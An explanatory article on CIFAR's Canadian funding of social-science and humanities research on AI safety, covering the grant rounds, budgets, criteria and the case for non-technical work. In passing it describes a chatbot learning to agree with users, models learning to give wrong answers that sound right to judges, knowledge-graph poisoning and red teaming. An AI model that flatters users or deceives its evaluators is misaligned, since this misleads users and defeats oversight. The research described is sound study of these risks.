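# Public funding of social-science and humanities research on AI safety: the CIFAR projects and the case for non-technical work

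## What non-technical AI safety research is

On 28 March 2026, CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, announced eight federally funded projects that study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) through the social sciences and humanities. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes teams that will test whether chatbots shift voters' opinions, work out how AI systems might be certified for professional roles, and design AI oversight led by Indigenous communities. Such research is often called non-technical AI safety research, to distinguish it from work on the AI models themselves.

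### The basic terms

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) call a system safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. Their definition covers how people deploy and use a system as well as its technical properties, but it excludes intentional harm. It would apply to a chatbot that mistakenly gives voters the wrong polling date, but not to a propagandist who uses a chatbot to write a thousand false leaflets. Funders often use a broader definition. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), the call for proposals that led to the eight projects, includes the question of how to limit the use of AI-generated content for fraud or for swaying political opinion. Anwar and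 colleagues also list malicious use among their 18 open challenges, although their definition of safety excludes it.

Much of the work concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. Developers train an LLM to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The model behind the first version of ChatGPT was near the frontier in late 2022 but is now far behind it.

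Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers, users or society want it to pursue. These groups may want different things, so researchers have to say whose wishes they mean. Anwar and colleagues call a system aligned when it is "trying" (their quotation marks) to behave as its developer intends. Suppose a developer wants accurate answers but trains a chatbot on users' ratings, and users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. The chatbot may learn to agree with everyone, which is a failure of alignment. If the same chatbot gives a wrong date only because its training text was old, that is a failure of ability, and the chatbot may still be aligned. Alignment in this narrow sense does not guarantee safety, because a developer can intend something harmful.

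Technical safety research is work on the AI system itself: training it, testing it, examining its internal workings, or defending it against attack. CIFAR pays for this work too. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes an earlier round of grants, in which Gauthier Gidel of the Université de Montréal set out to automate the search for weaknesses in LLMs, using methods borrowed from attacks on image-processing systems. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta works on failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. If, for example, a model gave a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, a tester who ran 10,000 conversations would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one, but a service handling ten million conversations a day would produce about ten daily. Jiang plans to apply statistical tools designed for rare events,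 which LLM evaluators currently underuse, according to CIFAR (2026).

The social sciences and humanities (SSH) include economics, psychology, political science, sociology, law, history and philosophy. SSH researchers who work on AI safety mostly study the people and institutions that deal with AI systems. For example, Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto plan to survey a nationally representative sample of voters in several waves and compare the attitudes of those who talk to a chatbot repeatedly with the attitudes of those who talk to it once.

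A sociotechnical approach, which researchers in any discipline can take, treats a system's safety as a product of the model together with the people, organisations and rules around it. Anwar and colleagues regard every LLM as a sociotechnical system. For example, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht has a project on medical chatbots that answer patients in a warm, caring tone. Whether the tone does harm depends on the model's words, how far patients and clinicians trust them, and whether the clinic has a rule for when a human must step in. Computer scientists also do sociotechnical research. At McGill University, Jackie Chi Kit Cheung and Jin Guo study how software engineers can keep control of AI coding tools. They gather the engineers' views, design interfaces with them and test the results.

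### One risk, five disciplines

The differences are easiest to see when several disciplines study the same problem. Suppose that, a week before an election, a voter asks a chatbot how a local candidate voted on hospital funding. The chatbot falsely says that she voted to close the local hospital, in a fluent answer that includes figures.

A machine-learning researcher wants to know why the model produced that sentence and how to make it produce fewer like it. The error may come from the training text or from a source that the chatbot consulted, such as a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between items (this person, member of, that party). Someone who slips a false link into the graph can mislead every chatbot that draws on it. Brooks reported that Ebrahim Bagheri, Jian Tang and Benjamin Fung are designing machine-learning defences to detect such tampering and limit its effects.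 Researchers can test a defence like theirs entirely on a computer by inserting false links, putting questions to the system, and counting the wrong answers with the defence on and off.

Psychologists are interested in whether a voter believes a chatbot's reply, whether she still believes it a month later, and whether a correction would undo its effect. The standard way to find out is a randomised experiment. Researchers record participants' opinions, randomly assign the participants to different conversations, and record their opinions again. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce is evidence that the conversation caused it. Political scientists run the same kind of experiment. Sevi and Mekik want to learn whether a chatbot persuades people because they have grown used to it or because it tailors its arguments to what they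 said before. Jean-François Godbout and colleagues will test how well AI can correct factual misconceptions among English- and French-speaking Canadians.

Economists study incentives. Checking political claims costs a developer money, and users may prefer a confident chatbot to one that keeps admitting ignorance. Economists therefore ask who bears the loss when a claim is false, and what would make accuracy profitable. One possibility is certification, in which an outside body tests a system for a particular job and buyers or regulators insist on the certificate. Jesse Perla, Kevin Leyton-Brown and Serena Wang are working on the theory of such certificates for professional roles in sectors like healthcare and finance, and their approach could also apply to chatbots that inform voters. Clemens Possnig, Elliot Creager and Rohit Lamba are studying how the public could vote on a chatbot's behaviour.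 An organised group might gain by misstating what it wants or how much it cares, so they are looking for voting rules that resist this.

A lawyer asks who is legally responsible for the false statement. It could be the developer, the company that put the model on its website, or a person who repeated the claim. The answer depends on the country and the statute, and Canada's statutes are about to change. The federal government plans an online safety regime to protect users of chatbots as well as social media, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026). If the candidate sues, the court also has to determine whether the record of the conversation is genuine. Bagheri, the computer scientist who works on knowledge graphs, also directs a CIFAR network with Maura Grossman on protecting courts from synthetic (AI-generated) content, according to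 Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*.

A historian might ask what happened when new channels of persuasion, such as cheap print or radio, first appeared, and which attempts to control them lasted. The comparison needs care because a chatbot, unlike a radio broadcast, replies to each person separately. CIFAR suggested drawing lessons from nuclear governance, aviation, biotechnology and financial regulation, and also invited work on the history of ideas about safety. For the hospital claim, that would mean studying when and why people began to treat a false political statement as a safety problem, when an earlier generation would have called it propaganda or libel. None of the eight projects CIFAR later funded is mainly historical.

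### Where the border blurs

Non-technical AI safety research can involve mathematics. Possnig, Creager and Lamba use mechanism design, a branch of economics in which researchers start from a desired outcome and prove theorems about which rules will lead self-interested people to bring it about. Perla's team draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, adapted to how people behave in practice. Inzlicht will use signal detection theory, a statistical method that can measure a person's ability to tell good advice from bad separately from their willingness to accept advice of any kind.

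Other teams in the same group of eight will build or modify software. Matt Ratto and Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto argue that current models often rely on surface correlations without understanding the norms and institutions behind them, a problem Davidson summed up as "sociologically naïve" AI. As part of their remedy, they plan to build causal-reasoning modules that would bring social context into a model's behaviour. Victoria Lemieux and her colleagues will combine a community-led governance model with decentralised computing and privacy-protecting technology. Godbout's collaborators include psychologists, as well as researchers at FAR.AI and Goodfire, which both do technical safety research.

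Technical researchers also draw on the social sciences. Gillian Hadfield, who received a grant in CIFAR's 2025 round, uses ideas from economics, cultural evolution, cognitive science and political science to study how AI agents reason about norms. She works with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Anwar and colleagues class five of their 18 challenges as "sociotechnical", including the choice of a model's values and the weakness of governance, and tell machine-learning readers that much of this material is technical too.

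Because of this overlap, CIFAR required lead investigators in the 2026 round to have a background in an SSH discipline, and encouraged them to partner with computer scientists. Ratto and Jin's software modules could therefore enter a competition for social scientists and humanists, while Cheung and Guo's study of working engineers had entered in 2025 alongside Gidel's automated attacks. The label "SSH project" reliably indicates who leads the work but indicates little about its methods.

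### CIFAR, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the research grant

CIFAR began as the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. According to CIFAR's *Our Story*, John Leyerle, a dean at the University of Toronto, began rallying support in 1978 for an institute that would foster basic research in the humanities and social sciences as well as the natural and life sciences. The institute was formally founded in August 1981 and opened in 1982. CIFAR is a charity supported by the governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec, and by foundations, companies and individual donors. In 2024–2025, its programmes brought together researchers from 167 institutions.

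Computer scientists know CIFAR for a programme that helped to develop deep learning, the technique behind today's LLMs. Geoffrey Hinton was leading it by early 2004, and its members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The eight projects of 2026 look more like an older CIFAR programme, on population health. In the 1980s its economists measured the cost of health, political scientists looked at how governments regulate it, psychologists questioned the language people use about it, and sociologists considered how technology would change the definition of health. CIFAR credits this group with establishing the social determinants of health, the finding that people's social, economic and environmental circumstances affect their health.

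The Canadian AI Safety Institute is much younger. The federal government launched it on 12 November 2024 within Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department responsible for industry and research (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). Its stated goal is to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand and act on the risks of advanced systems. Those risks range from impersonation and fraud to systems that hinder human oversight. The institute conducts research, tests models jointly with counterparts abroad and publishes guidance. It shares the initials CAISI with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a separate body. In June 2026 the Prime Minister promised to expand the institute's capacity to evaluate AI models, which is largely technical work.

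The institute's research runs in two streams. In the government-directed stream, the National Research Council of Canada, a federal research agency, carries out projects on government priorities such as cybersecurity. In the investigator-led stream, researchers propose their own questions, and CIFAR manages the funding through the CAISI Research Program at CIFAR. CIFAR calls the programme independent. The government pays for it, and a council of experts advises CIFAR on how to run it, although CIFAR says the council includes representatives of the National Research Council. In December 2024, CIFAR's *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program* (2024) named two scientific leaders from different disciplines. Régis is a professor of law at the Université de Montréal and Papernot is a professor of engineering at the University of Toronto, according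 to IVADO (2024), a Montréal-based AI research consortium.

The eight projects came out of the investigator-led stream, which followed a procedure common to most public research grants. The funder first publishes a call that lists the themes it wants studied, the rules on who may apply and a deadline. CIFAR opened its call in October 2025 and allowed topics that it had not listed. Applicants submit a written plan with their research question, method, timetable and budget. Members of the council and outside experts then judge the plans against criteria that CIFAR published with the call. The successful teams receive an award that covers direct research costs, such as salaries for students and staff, equipment, travel and computing time.

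In return for funding, each team must submit a written report to CIFAR on its main findings and their impact after the first year, and another within 45 days of the project's end. Each team also presents its findings to the council and speaks at the programme's annual meeting. CIFAR required the projects to start before 31 March 2026, so the first written reports are due around spring 2027. The project descriptions that CIFAR published in March 2026 date from the award stage and set out what the teams intend to do.

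## The CIFAR programme: calls, criteria and awards

### Why CIFAR and the government pay

CIFAR made the case for bringing social scientists and humanists into AI safety in its October 2025 call for proposals. It accepted that technical research is central to making AI safe, but argued that advanced systems increasingly take in and produce "complex cultural data", which somebody has to interpret in context. For example, a word may be an insult from a stranger but a sign of affection between friends, so a filter that blocks every use of the word will also block the affectionate ones. CIFAR considered humanists and social scientists the best trained to make such judgements.

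CIFAR also wanted expertise in institutional design, moral reasoning, public accountability and historical precedents. It said that AI is already part of society, so attempts to reduce the risks must account for how people and systems affect each other. It expected SSH scholars to do more than comment on finished products, and suggested that they could help design training strategies, model architectures and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). It was also open to scholars who would question the idea of safety itself.

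Funders write calls to attract applicants, so the call is better evidence of CIFAR's motives than of the value of the research. CIFAR referred readers to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* for the range of risks but gave no example of a system that social-science and humanities research had made safer.

The programme's two co-directors had given a more practical reason at a webinar eight months earlier. Catherine Régis said that people would not adopt AI if they thought it unsafe, and Nicolas Papernot called safety a prerequisite for adoption (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). Régis acknowledged that companies spend vastly more on developing AI than governments spend on studying its safety, but she wanted countries to pay for independent public research because the gap would otherwise widen. When CIFAR announced its first ten grants,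 she gave a simpler reason: "There’s a lot of things that we still don’t know" (iNFOnews, *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*).

In the webinar, the co-directors said they planned to start with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, loss of privacy and discrimination, and to address the possible long-term threat to humanity's survival later. Psychologists and political scientists can study most of those near-term harms among people who already use chatbots. CIFAR had promised on its programme page to address both short-term and long-term risks of frontier systems, so the co-directors were only postponing work on the long-term ones. They did exclude the environmental impact of AI, to keep the budget for safety.

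The federal government also ties safety to adoption. In June 2026 it launched a national strategy, AI for All, which aims to raise the share of Canadian businesses using AI from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from the federal industry department (ISED), treats low public trust as one of the main obstacles. ISED cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems, and reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

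Research that makes AI safer will sometimes reduce people's trust in it. Suppose Michael Inzlicht finds that patients accept bad advice from a chatbot because it sounds caring. The sensible response would be to make patients more wary of that chatbot, which could slow its adoption in clinics. A government that wanted only adoption would have little use for the finding. It would still fit CIFAR's call, in which CIFAR asked how to mitigate the psychological harm that chatbots might do. But CIFAR also asked how public perceptions of safety affect "the speed and scale of AI integration into society", so adoption was a motive too.

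### What the October 2025 call asked for

CIFAR grouped its questions into four areas of interest:

- **Governance, institutions and public engagement.** This area covered the norms and international arrangements that could oversee frontier AI, the balance of power between companies, governments and the public, and ways for citizens to take part in decisions.
- **Risk, uncertainty and societal foresight.** CIFAR asked about effects on well-being, relationships and work, about lessons from other industries, and about new methods for studying safety.
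- **Ethics and value alignment.** Applicants could ask what alignment means in different cultures, which legal frameworks should apply in high-stakes settings, or how media stories shape trust in frontier models.
- **Generative AI and synthetic content.** The questions here dealt with the spread of AI-generated material, methods for showing where a text or image came from, and the psychological effects of using chatbots. One asked how to collect training data that makes a model safer, which is normally a problem for computer scientists.

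Applicants also had to explain how their project served the research priorities of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Those priorities are synthetic content, alignment, the safer design and deployment of AI, the real-world effects of complex systems, and the governance of risk. They are broad enough to cover most of CIFAR's own questions, but they limit the independence of a programme that CIFAR describes as independently led.

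One or two principal investigators could submit a proposal, and each needed a faculty position at a Canadian university. CIFAR required the primary investigator to have SSH expertise, and its examples included sociology, economics, history, legal studies and media studies. Psychology was not among the examples, but the list was not exhaustive, and Inzlicht, a psychologist, won an award. Other team members could come from outside Canada or outside universities. Jean-François Godbout's team includes Gordon Pennycook and David Rand of Cornell University, and Victoria Lemieux's includes Robin Billy of the Secwepemc Nation.

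Each project could receive up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years, or C$140,000 in all. That is a modest sum even for a survey. If a polling firm charged C$10 for each completed questionnaire, questioning 2,000 voters three times would cost C$60,000, most of a year's funding. CIFAR also capped spending on computing at 20 per cent of a project's costs, or C$28,000 for a team with the full award. That would pay for running existing models but not for training a frontier model.

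Applications were open for six weeks, from 3 October to 14 November 2025, and required a project description of at most seven pages. According to Lowey, the research council that helped judge the proposals had nine members besides the co-directors when CIFAR named it in February 2025. They came from the National Research Council, the University of British Columbia and the country's three national AI institutes, which are the Vector Institute (Toronto), Mila (Montréal) and Amii (Edmonton).

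CIFAR published the weight of each criterion:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Potential societal impact | 35% |
| Originality and significance | 25% |
| Research excellence of the applicants | 15% |
| Feasibility | 15% |
| Multidisciplinarity of the team | 10% |

With these weights, a very original proposal can lose to a more conventional one that promises a practical result. CIFAR's call does not specify a marking scale, but suppose that reviewers mark each criterion out of ten. A historian, working alone, proposes to study how earlier societies came to define certain technologies as dangerous. She gets 9 for originality, excellence and feasibility, 5 for societal impact and 3 for multidisciplinarity, for a weighted score of 7.0. A psychologist with a computer scientist on the team gets 6 for originality and 8 for everything else, and scores 7.5. With 8 for impact, the historian would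 have scored 8.05 and won. These invented marks show how much depends on the applicant's account of who will use the research. CIFAR's examples of impact were informing policy, mitigating harm, enhancing public trust and including disadvantaged groups.

### Four rounds of awards

By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had announced 24 projects in four rounds.

| Round | Announced | Projects | Amount for each | Total | Type of work |
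|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Grants | June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 for one year | C$1.0 million | Mostly technical |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 over two years | C$1.4 million | Mixed teams building tools |
| Alignment projects | February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second | C$0.66 million | Technical |
| SSH Catalyst Projects | March 2026 | 8 | Up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years | Over C$1 million | Led by SSH researchers |

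Seven of the ten grants in the first round went to technical work. As Brooks reported, Yoshua Bengio is training AI to give more trustworthy explanations, and Alán Aspuru-Guzik is designing a safety system for automated chemistry laboratories that includes a device like an aircraft's black box. The other three draw on the social sciences to some degree: Gillian Hadfield's work on norms, the study by Jackie Chi Kit Cheung and Jin Guo of how engineers use coding tools, and CIPHER, in which Matthew Taylor and Brian McQuinn combine AI with human expertise to detect foreign interference.

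The Solution Networks are much larger. Each brings together up to six people from different disciplines to work towards something that others can use. Brooks (2025) introduced the first two in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*. One, whose members include legal scholars, is developing a free tool to help courts identify AI-generated evidence. The other is building tests and remedies for models that misread Nigerian Pidgin English as offensive. The International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries, shares the cost of the second network.

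CIFAR awarded the four alignment grants as part of an international project led by the UK AI Security Institute. CIFAR listed the AI company Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences among the project's other backers. The Canadian projects use game theory, statistics and physics. CIFAR gave its commitment as C$1 million in its headline, but four grants of C$165,000 come to C$660,000. A second year for all four would raise the total to C$1.32 million.

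In its October 2025 call, CIFAR expected to fund up to six SSH projects, but it funded eight. It seems to have added money rather than made each award smaller. Six awards at the limit of C$140,000 would have cost C$840,000, whereas Davidson gave the total for the eight as over C$1 million, an average of more than C$125,000 each. CIFAR gave no reason for the increase.

An SSH team can receive 40 per cent more in total than a team in the 2025 Catalyst round, but over two years instead of one, so its annual budget is 30 per cent smaller. The alignment teams get more than twice as much per year as the SSH teams, and they also get specialised computing resources.

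### The SSH share of the money

If CIFAR kept to its limit of C$140,000 per project, the eight awards cost between C$1.0 million and C$1.12 million. That is about 4 per cent of the C$27 million the government gave CIFAR for the whole programme, but about a quarter of what CIFAR had committed to projects by March 2026.

The smaller figure is low mainly because CIFAR had committed so little of the C$27 million. ISED confirms the amount in the federal record of the contribution agreement and gives the period as 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. When CIFAR announced the SSH projects, just under a third of that period had passed, and the four rounds totalled about C$4.1 million, or 15 per cent of the money. CIFAR could still change the balance considerably. If it ran a similar SSH round in each of the next two years, for example, the SSH share of the full C$27 million would rise to between 11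 and 12 per cent. Some of the money must also cover the programme's running costs.

The larger figure depends on how one counts the other rounds. The base case in the table below includes one year of the alignment grants and the full value of both Solution Networks, and counts only the eight March 2026 projects as SSH. Each other row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Total for all projects | SSH share |
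|---|---|---|
| Base case | C$4.06–4.18 million | 25–27% |
| All four alignment projects get a second year | C$4.72–4.84 million | 21–23% |
| IDRC pays the whole cost of the dialect network | C$3.36–3.48 million | 30–32% |
| The courts network counts as SSH | C$4.06–4.18 million | 42–44% |

The third row is an extreme case because IDRC is only a co-funder, but CIFAR did not publish each funder's share. The last row makes the most difference, and it has some justification, since the network deals with a legal problem and one of its two directors, Maura Grossman, works partly at a law school. But the network's main product will be software, and its other director, Ebrahim Bagheri, is a computer scientist. A quarter is therefore a fair estimate for work led by SSH researchers, but too low for all the work they take part in.

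*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports C$2.4 million for 12 projects, which matches the 2025 total for the first two rounds. It also mentions a Vector Institute study of 11 leading AI models and a Mila project on the risks of companion chatbots. Neither is among the 12, so these calculations exclude any money the programme may have given them.

CIFAR's terminology does not distinguish SSH from technical work, because Davidson described the whole programme as addressing "sociotechnical challenges". In her account, these include cyberattacks, inaccurate models and the loss of human control, as well as discrimination and disinformation. Counting every project with that label as social science would put the SSH share close to 100 per cent.

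The government does not appear to have required CIFAR to spend anything on SSH. In its summary of the agreement, ISED lists the results it expects: new knowledge and skills, collaboration between universities and other sectors, information for policymakers, trained researchers, and the transfer of knowledge. The summary reserves no money for any discipline. The full contract may contain further conditions, but on the published terms CIFAR chose to hold the SSH round and could decide not to hold another.

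### The eight projects and their methods

Davidson gives the lead researchers' universities but not their departments. The fields below are therefore those of each project's subject and methods.

- **Jean-François Godbout (Université de Montréal), political science and psychology:** experiments in English and French on whether AI can correct false beliefs.
- **Semra Sevi and Can Mekik (University of Toronto), political science:** a survey experiment that compares repeated conversations with a chatbot to single ones.
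- **Michael Inzlicht (University of Toronto), psychology:** large-scale experiments on trust in chatbots that express empathy.
- **Seth Wynes and Sam Johnson (University of Waterloo), political psychology:** survey experiments and small citizens' panels to test safeguards against biased AI advice.
- **Clemens Possnig and Elliot Creager (University of Waterloo), economics and computer science:** mathematical theory of how a community could vote on a model's behaviour.
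- **Jesse Perla, Kevin Leyton-Brown and Serena Wang (University of British Columbia), economics and computer science:** economic and game theory for certifying AI in professional roles.
- **Matt Ratto and Zhijing Jin (University of Toronto), sociology and computer science:** software that brings social context into a model's reasoning.
- **Victoria Lemieux (University of British Columbia), Indigenous governance:** a community-led model of AI oversight, which the team will design with Indigenous partners and try out in practice.

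CIFAR wrote in its call that "the qualitative, interpretive, and humanistic disciplines" had particular insights to offer, but four of the eight projects are mainly experiments on people and two are mainly economic theory. As announced, no project relies mainly on archives, long interviews, legal analysis or the close reading of texts. Lemieux's project is closest to the work CIFAR described because it draws on the Haudenosaunee Great Law of Peace, the founding constitution of a confederacy of Indigenous nations. Godbout's team will also consider the ethics of adapting an AI's answers to a person's way of thinking.

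Eight awards are too few to show whether the reviewers preferred quantitative to interpretive research, and CIFAR has not published the number of applications or the fields they came from. If half of the applicants had proposed experiments or economic theory and the reviewers had ignored method, such projects would still have won six or more of the eight awards about one time in seven. Experimenters and economists may also have applied in greater numbers because many already worked on chatbots or had partners in computer science.

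The criteria probably had some effect too. A psychologist can propose to measure whether a safeguard reduces the number of people who believe a false claim, and can name a regulator who might want the result. A philosopher trying to clarify what "harm" means will find it harder to show societal impact within two years, though a regulator may need that definition before anyone can measure harm. If CIFAR wants more interpretive work, it could give societal impact less weight or reserve some awards for such work. The current projects are likely to produce more evidence about how individuals respond to chatbots, and about which rules should work in theory, than about how institutions have dealt with dangerous technologies.

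### The 2026 call for Solution Networks

CIFAR's next call was less open to interpretive work. It invited teams to apply by 21 April 2026 for up to three new Solution Networks, according to Memorial University's notice to its researchers, *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026). The call had two streams, one on reducing the risks of synthetic content and the other on AI safety in the Global South (mainly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

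CIFAR ruled out proposals that "focus solely on technical solutions", such as improvements to machine-learning algorithms. A team that wanted only to build a more accurate deepfake detector would therefore be ineligible. CIFAR also ruled out proposals whose main aim was new knowledge to advance a field of study, which would exclude a historian who wanted only to explain how courts came to accept photographs as evidence. Networks must produce prototypes, practices or tools, which can be technical or concern governance. The team and the historian could apply together if they planned, for instance, to give judges a detector along with a procedure for using its results.

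The synthetic-content stream requires at least one member with expertise in the social sciences, humanities or law, and at least one with technical expertise in AI. A social-science or humanities scholar can therefore be essential to a network without leading it, which was not the case in the Catalyst round. Memorial University lists no such expertise requirement for the Global South stream, where the conditions concern members' countries. In both streams, at least one member must belong to one of the three national AI institutes.

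New networks could also reduce the share of funding that goes to SSH-led projects. If CIFAR funded three new networks at the 2025 rate of C$700,000, its total commitments would rise to about C$6.2 million, and the eight SSH projects would make up 16 to 18 per cent of that. The programme's latest known awards are the March 2026 projects, whose teams will present their work at an annual meeting scheduled for fall 2026.

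In May 2026, Serena Wang, who works on the SSH certification project, became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. The chairs programme is another federal scheme that CIFAR runs, and it gives leading AI researchers long-term funding. CIFAR (2026) announced C$24 million for 42 new and renewed chairs, an average of about C$570,000 each, which is roughly four times the most that an SSH team could receive.

### Safety money in the June 2026 strategy

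In the AI for All strategy, the government promised C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute. According to ISED, the institute will use it to monitor new risks from AI, carry out technical research and evaluate models openly. This is about 2 per cent of the strategy's funding, whether measured against the C$2.3 billion total that Riehl (2026) reported in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* or the initial investment of C$2.7 billion that the law firm Gowling WLG later gave. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reported that the strategy also contained C$130 million to turn AI research into commercial products.

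It is not entirely clear that the C$50 million is new money, because the institute's original budget was the same amount. In November 2024, the Government of Canada put that budget at C$50 million over five years, of which just over half went to CIFAR. The wording of the strategy suggests that the C$50 million is additional. ISED writes of expanding the institute, and it generally says when other items in the strategy use money from the 2025 federal budget, but it does not say so for this one.

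The timing is less certain. The Prime Minister of Canada presented AI for All as a programme for the next five years. If the new money covers the same period, it adds C$10 million a year and roughly doubles the institute's annual budget while it overlaps with the existing funding. But ISED gives no yearly amounts for it. Godbillon-Vasseur and Kramer noted in *Canada's National AI Strategy*, their brief for OCAD University in Toronto, that the government had not yet committed specific spending to particular departments. The federal budget of 5 November 2026 does not seem to have settled the question, since BetaKit's summary of its AI measures, *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* (2026), includes no item for the institute.

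There is also no sign that SSH researchers will receive part of the C$50 million. Two of its three stated purposes, technical research and the evaluation of models, are mainly work for computer scientists. The third, tracking emerging risks, could include social research, such as a survey of victims of voice-cloning fraud, but ISED does not say that it will. ISED also does not mention CIFAR's research programme in connection with the money.

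The strategy takes up several subjects that the eight projects study. The government plans a Canada Trusted AI Certification programme, which will face some of the problems that Perla's team is working on, and it promises to support Indigenous-led AI initiatives. It will also monitor the effects of AI on society and the labour market through an existing programme at Statistics Canada, the national statistical agency. This monitoring is social research in the ordinary sense, but ISED does not say how much it will spend on it and lists it under skills and jobs, not safety.

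The government has since committed much more to technical safety research. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) reports that Canada will invest C$150 million, and Germany €100 million, in LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montréal in 2025 to develop AI systems that are safe by design. The Canadian contribution, announced in September 2026, is three times the C$50 million for the institute and at least 130 times the cost of the eight SSH projects.

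In its November budget, the government also raised the possibility of a Technology Stability Board, which would assess whether advanced models are safe and remain under human control. According to BetaKit, it is still exploring the idea. Such a board would need technical evaluators to test the models. It would also need a way to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should have a say in that decision. These were among the questions CIFAR had put to SSH researchers a year earlier.

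## The argument that technical work is not enough

CIFAR justified its round for social scientists and humanists partly by saying that AI systems handle cultural material that someone has to interpret. Four arguments published between 2019 and 2026 reach the stronger conclusion that work on models alone cannot make AI safe. They rest on different premises and support different kinds of research, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

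### People make errors when they judge AI

The earliest argument came from two researchers then at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In outline, Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, reasoned like this:

1. Human values are too detailed for anyone to write down as rules, so developers ask people which of two answers is better and train a model on the replies.
2. The replies contain errors, because people are biased, lack expert knowledge or cannot think a hard question through.
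3. A model trained on the replies learns the errors, and a capable one can learn to give wrong answers that sound right to its judges.
4. Some ways of asking produce fewer errors than others, and only experiments on people can show which.

They concluded that alignment needs social scientists, since most AI safety researchers know machine learning but have not learned to design experiments on people.

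Irving and Askell applied this argument to debate, a training method in which two AI systems give rival answers to a question and argue in front of a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The developer trains each system only to win, so the method works only if honesty is the best way to win, and that depends on the judge. A judge who can follow arguments they could not have invented may reach answers beyond their own knowledge, but one who likes to hear their prejudices confirmed will reward the system that confirms them. They suspected that debate corrects the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and worsens the errors of those below it, but they did not know which side most people are on.

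AI systems could not hold such debates in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters. In one pilot, two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued over which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and the one pixel each revealed at the end. The honest player usually won. Irving and Askell distrusted the result because a judge could expose a human liar by demanding as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which might not work on a machine.

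In another, less successful pilot, two debaters argued over a problem in theoretical computer science before a lay judge, who misunderstood the question and picked the dishonest debater. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so it went uncorrected. In the next debate, Irving and Askell solved this by letting the judge ask questions. Better debaters alone might not have revealed the problem, which supports Irving and Askell's fourth premise.

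They also wanted to know whether groups judge better than individuals. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows that the answer depends on how likely each member is to be right. If 11 judges each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, that falls to about 25 per cent. Judges who share a prejudice are not independent, so adding more of them helps less than the theorem suggests.

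The argument has held up fairly well, although its first premise applies to less of AI training than it once did. Developers now also train models on tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing code that must pass tests, where the errors to worry about are in the tests. People's ratings still matter for advice, tone and contested questions. Current chatbots can argue in ordinary language, so researchers no longer need people to play the debaters, but they still need to know how good the judges are.

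The argument less clearly supports social science in general. Irving and Askell announced in 2019 that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists. In *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, a computational cognitive scientist who had spent years looking for a way to contribute later estimated that there were zero to two such jobs a year. They suited people with doctorates who could run experiments, program and work with machine-learning teams. One applicant to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported being asked early on about neural networks and coding but not about research on people.

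That estimate was about jobs at a few organisations, and a public grant can pay for experiments that no company is hiring for. Even so, the four premises support funding experimental psychology and related fields, but give no reason to fund a historian. They also do not quite match CIFAR's choices, because the experiments it funded will study voters, patients and other users of AI, not the people whose ratings train the models.

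### Harm depends on how people use a model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write an email reminding a colleague of a project deadline, with a link to click. The email is harmless unless the link leads to a page that steals passwords, and the model cannot see the page. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) used this example in *AI safety is not a model property* to argue that the same output can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another, and that a model often lacks the information to tell which setting it is in. If both premises are true, tests and fixes confined to the model will miss some harm and also block some innocent use, since a developer could not stop a model from writing fraudulent emails without stopping it from writing legitimate ones.

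They made four recommendations. Defences against misuse should mostly be placed where attacks arrive, as email scanners and website blocklists are. Assessors should measure how much risk a new model adds beyond what people can already do without it. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, should serve as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Outsiders should lead red teaming, because a developer gains nothing by discovering a misuse that it cannot prevent.

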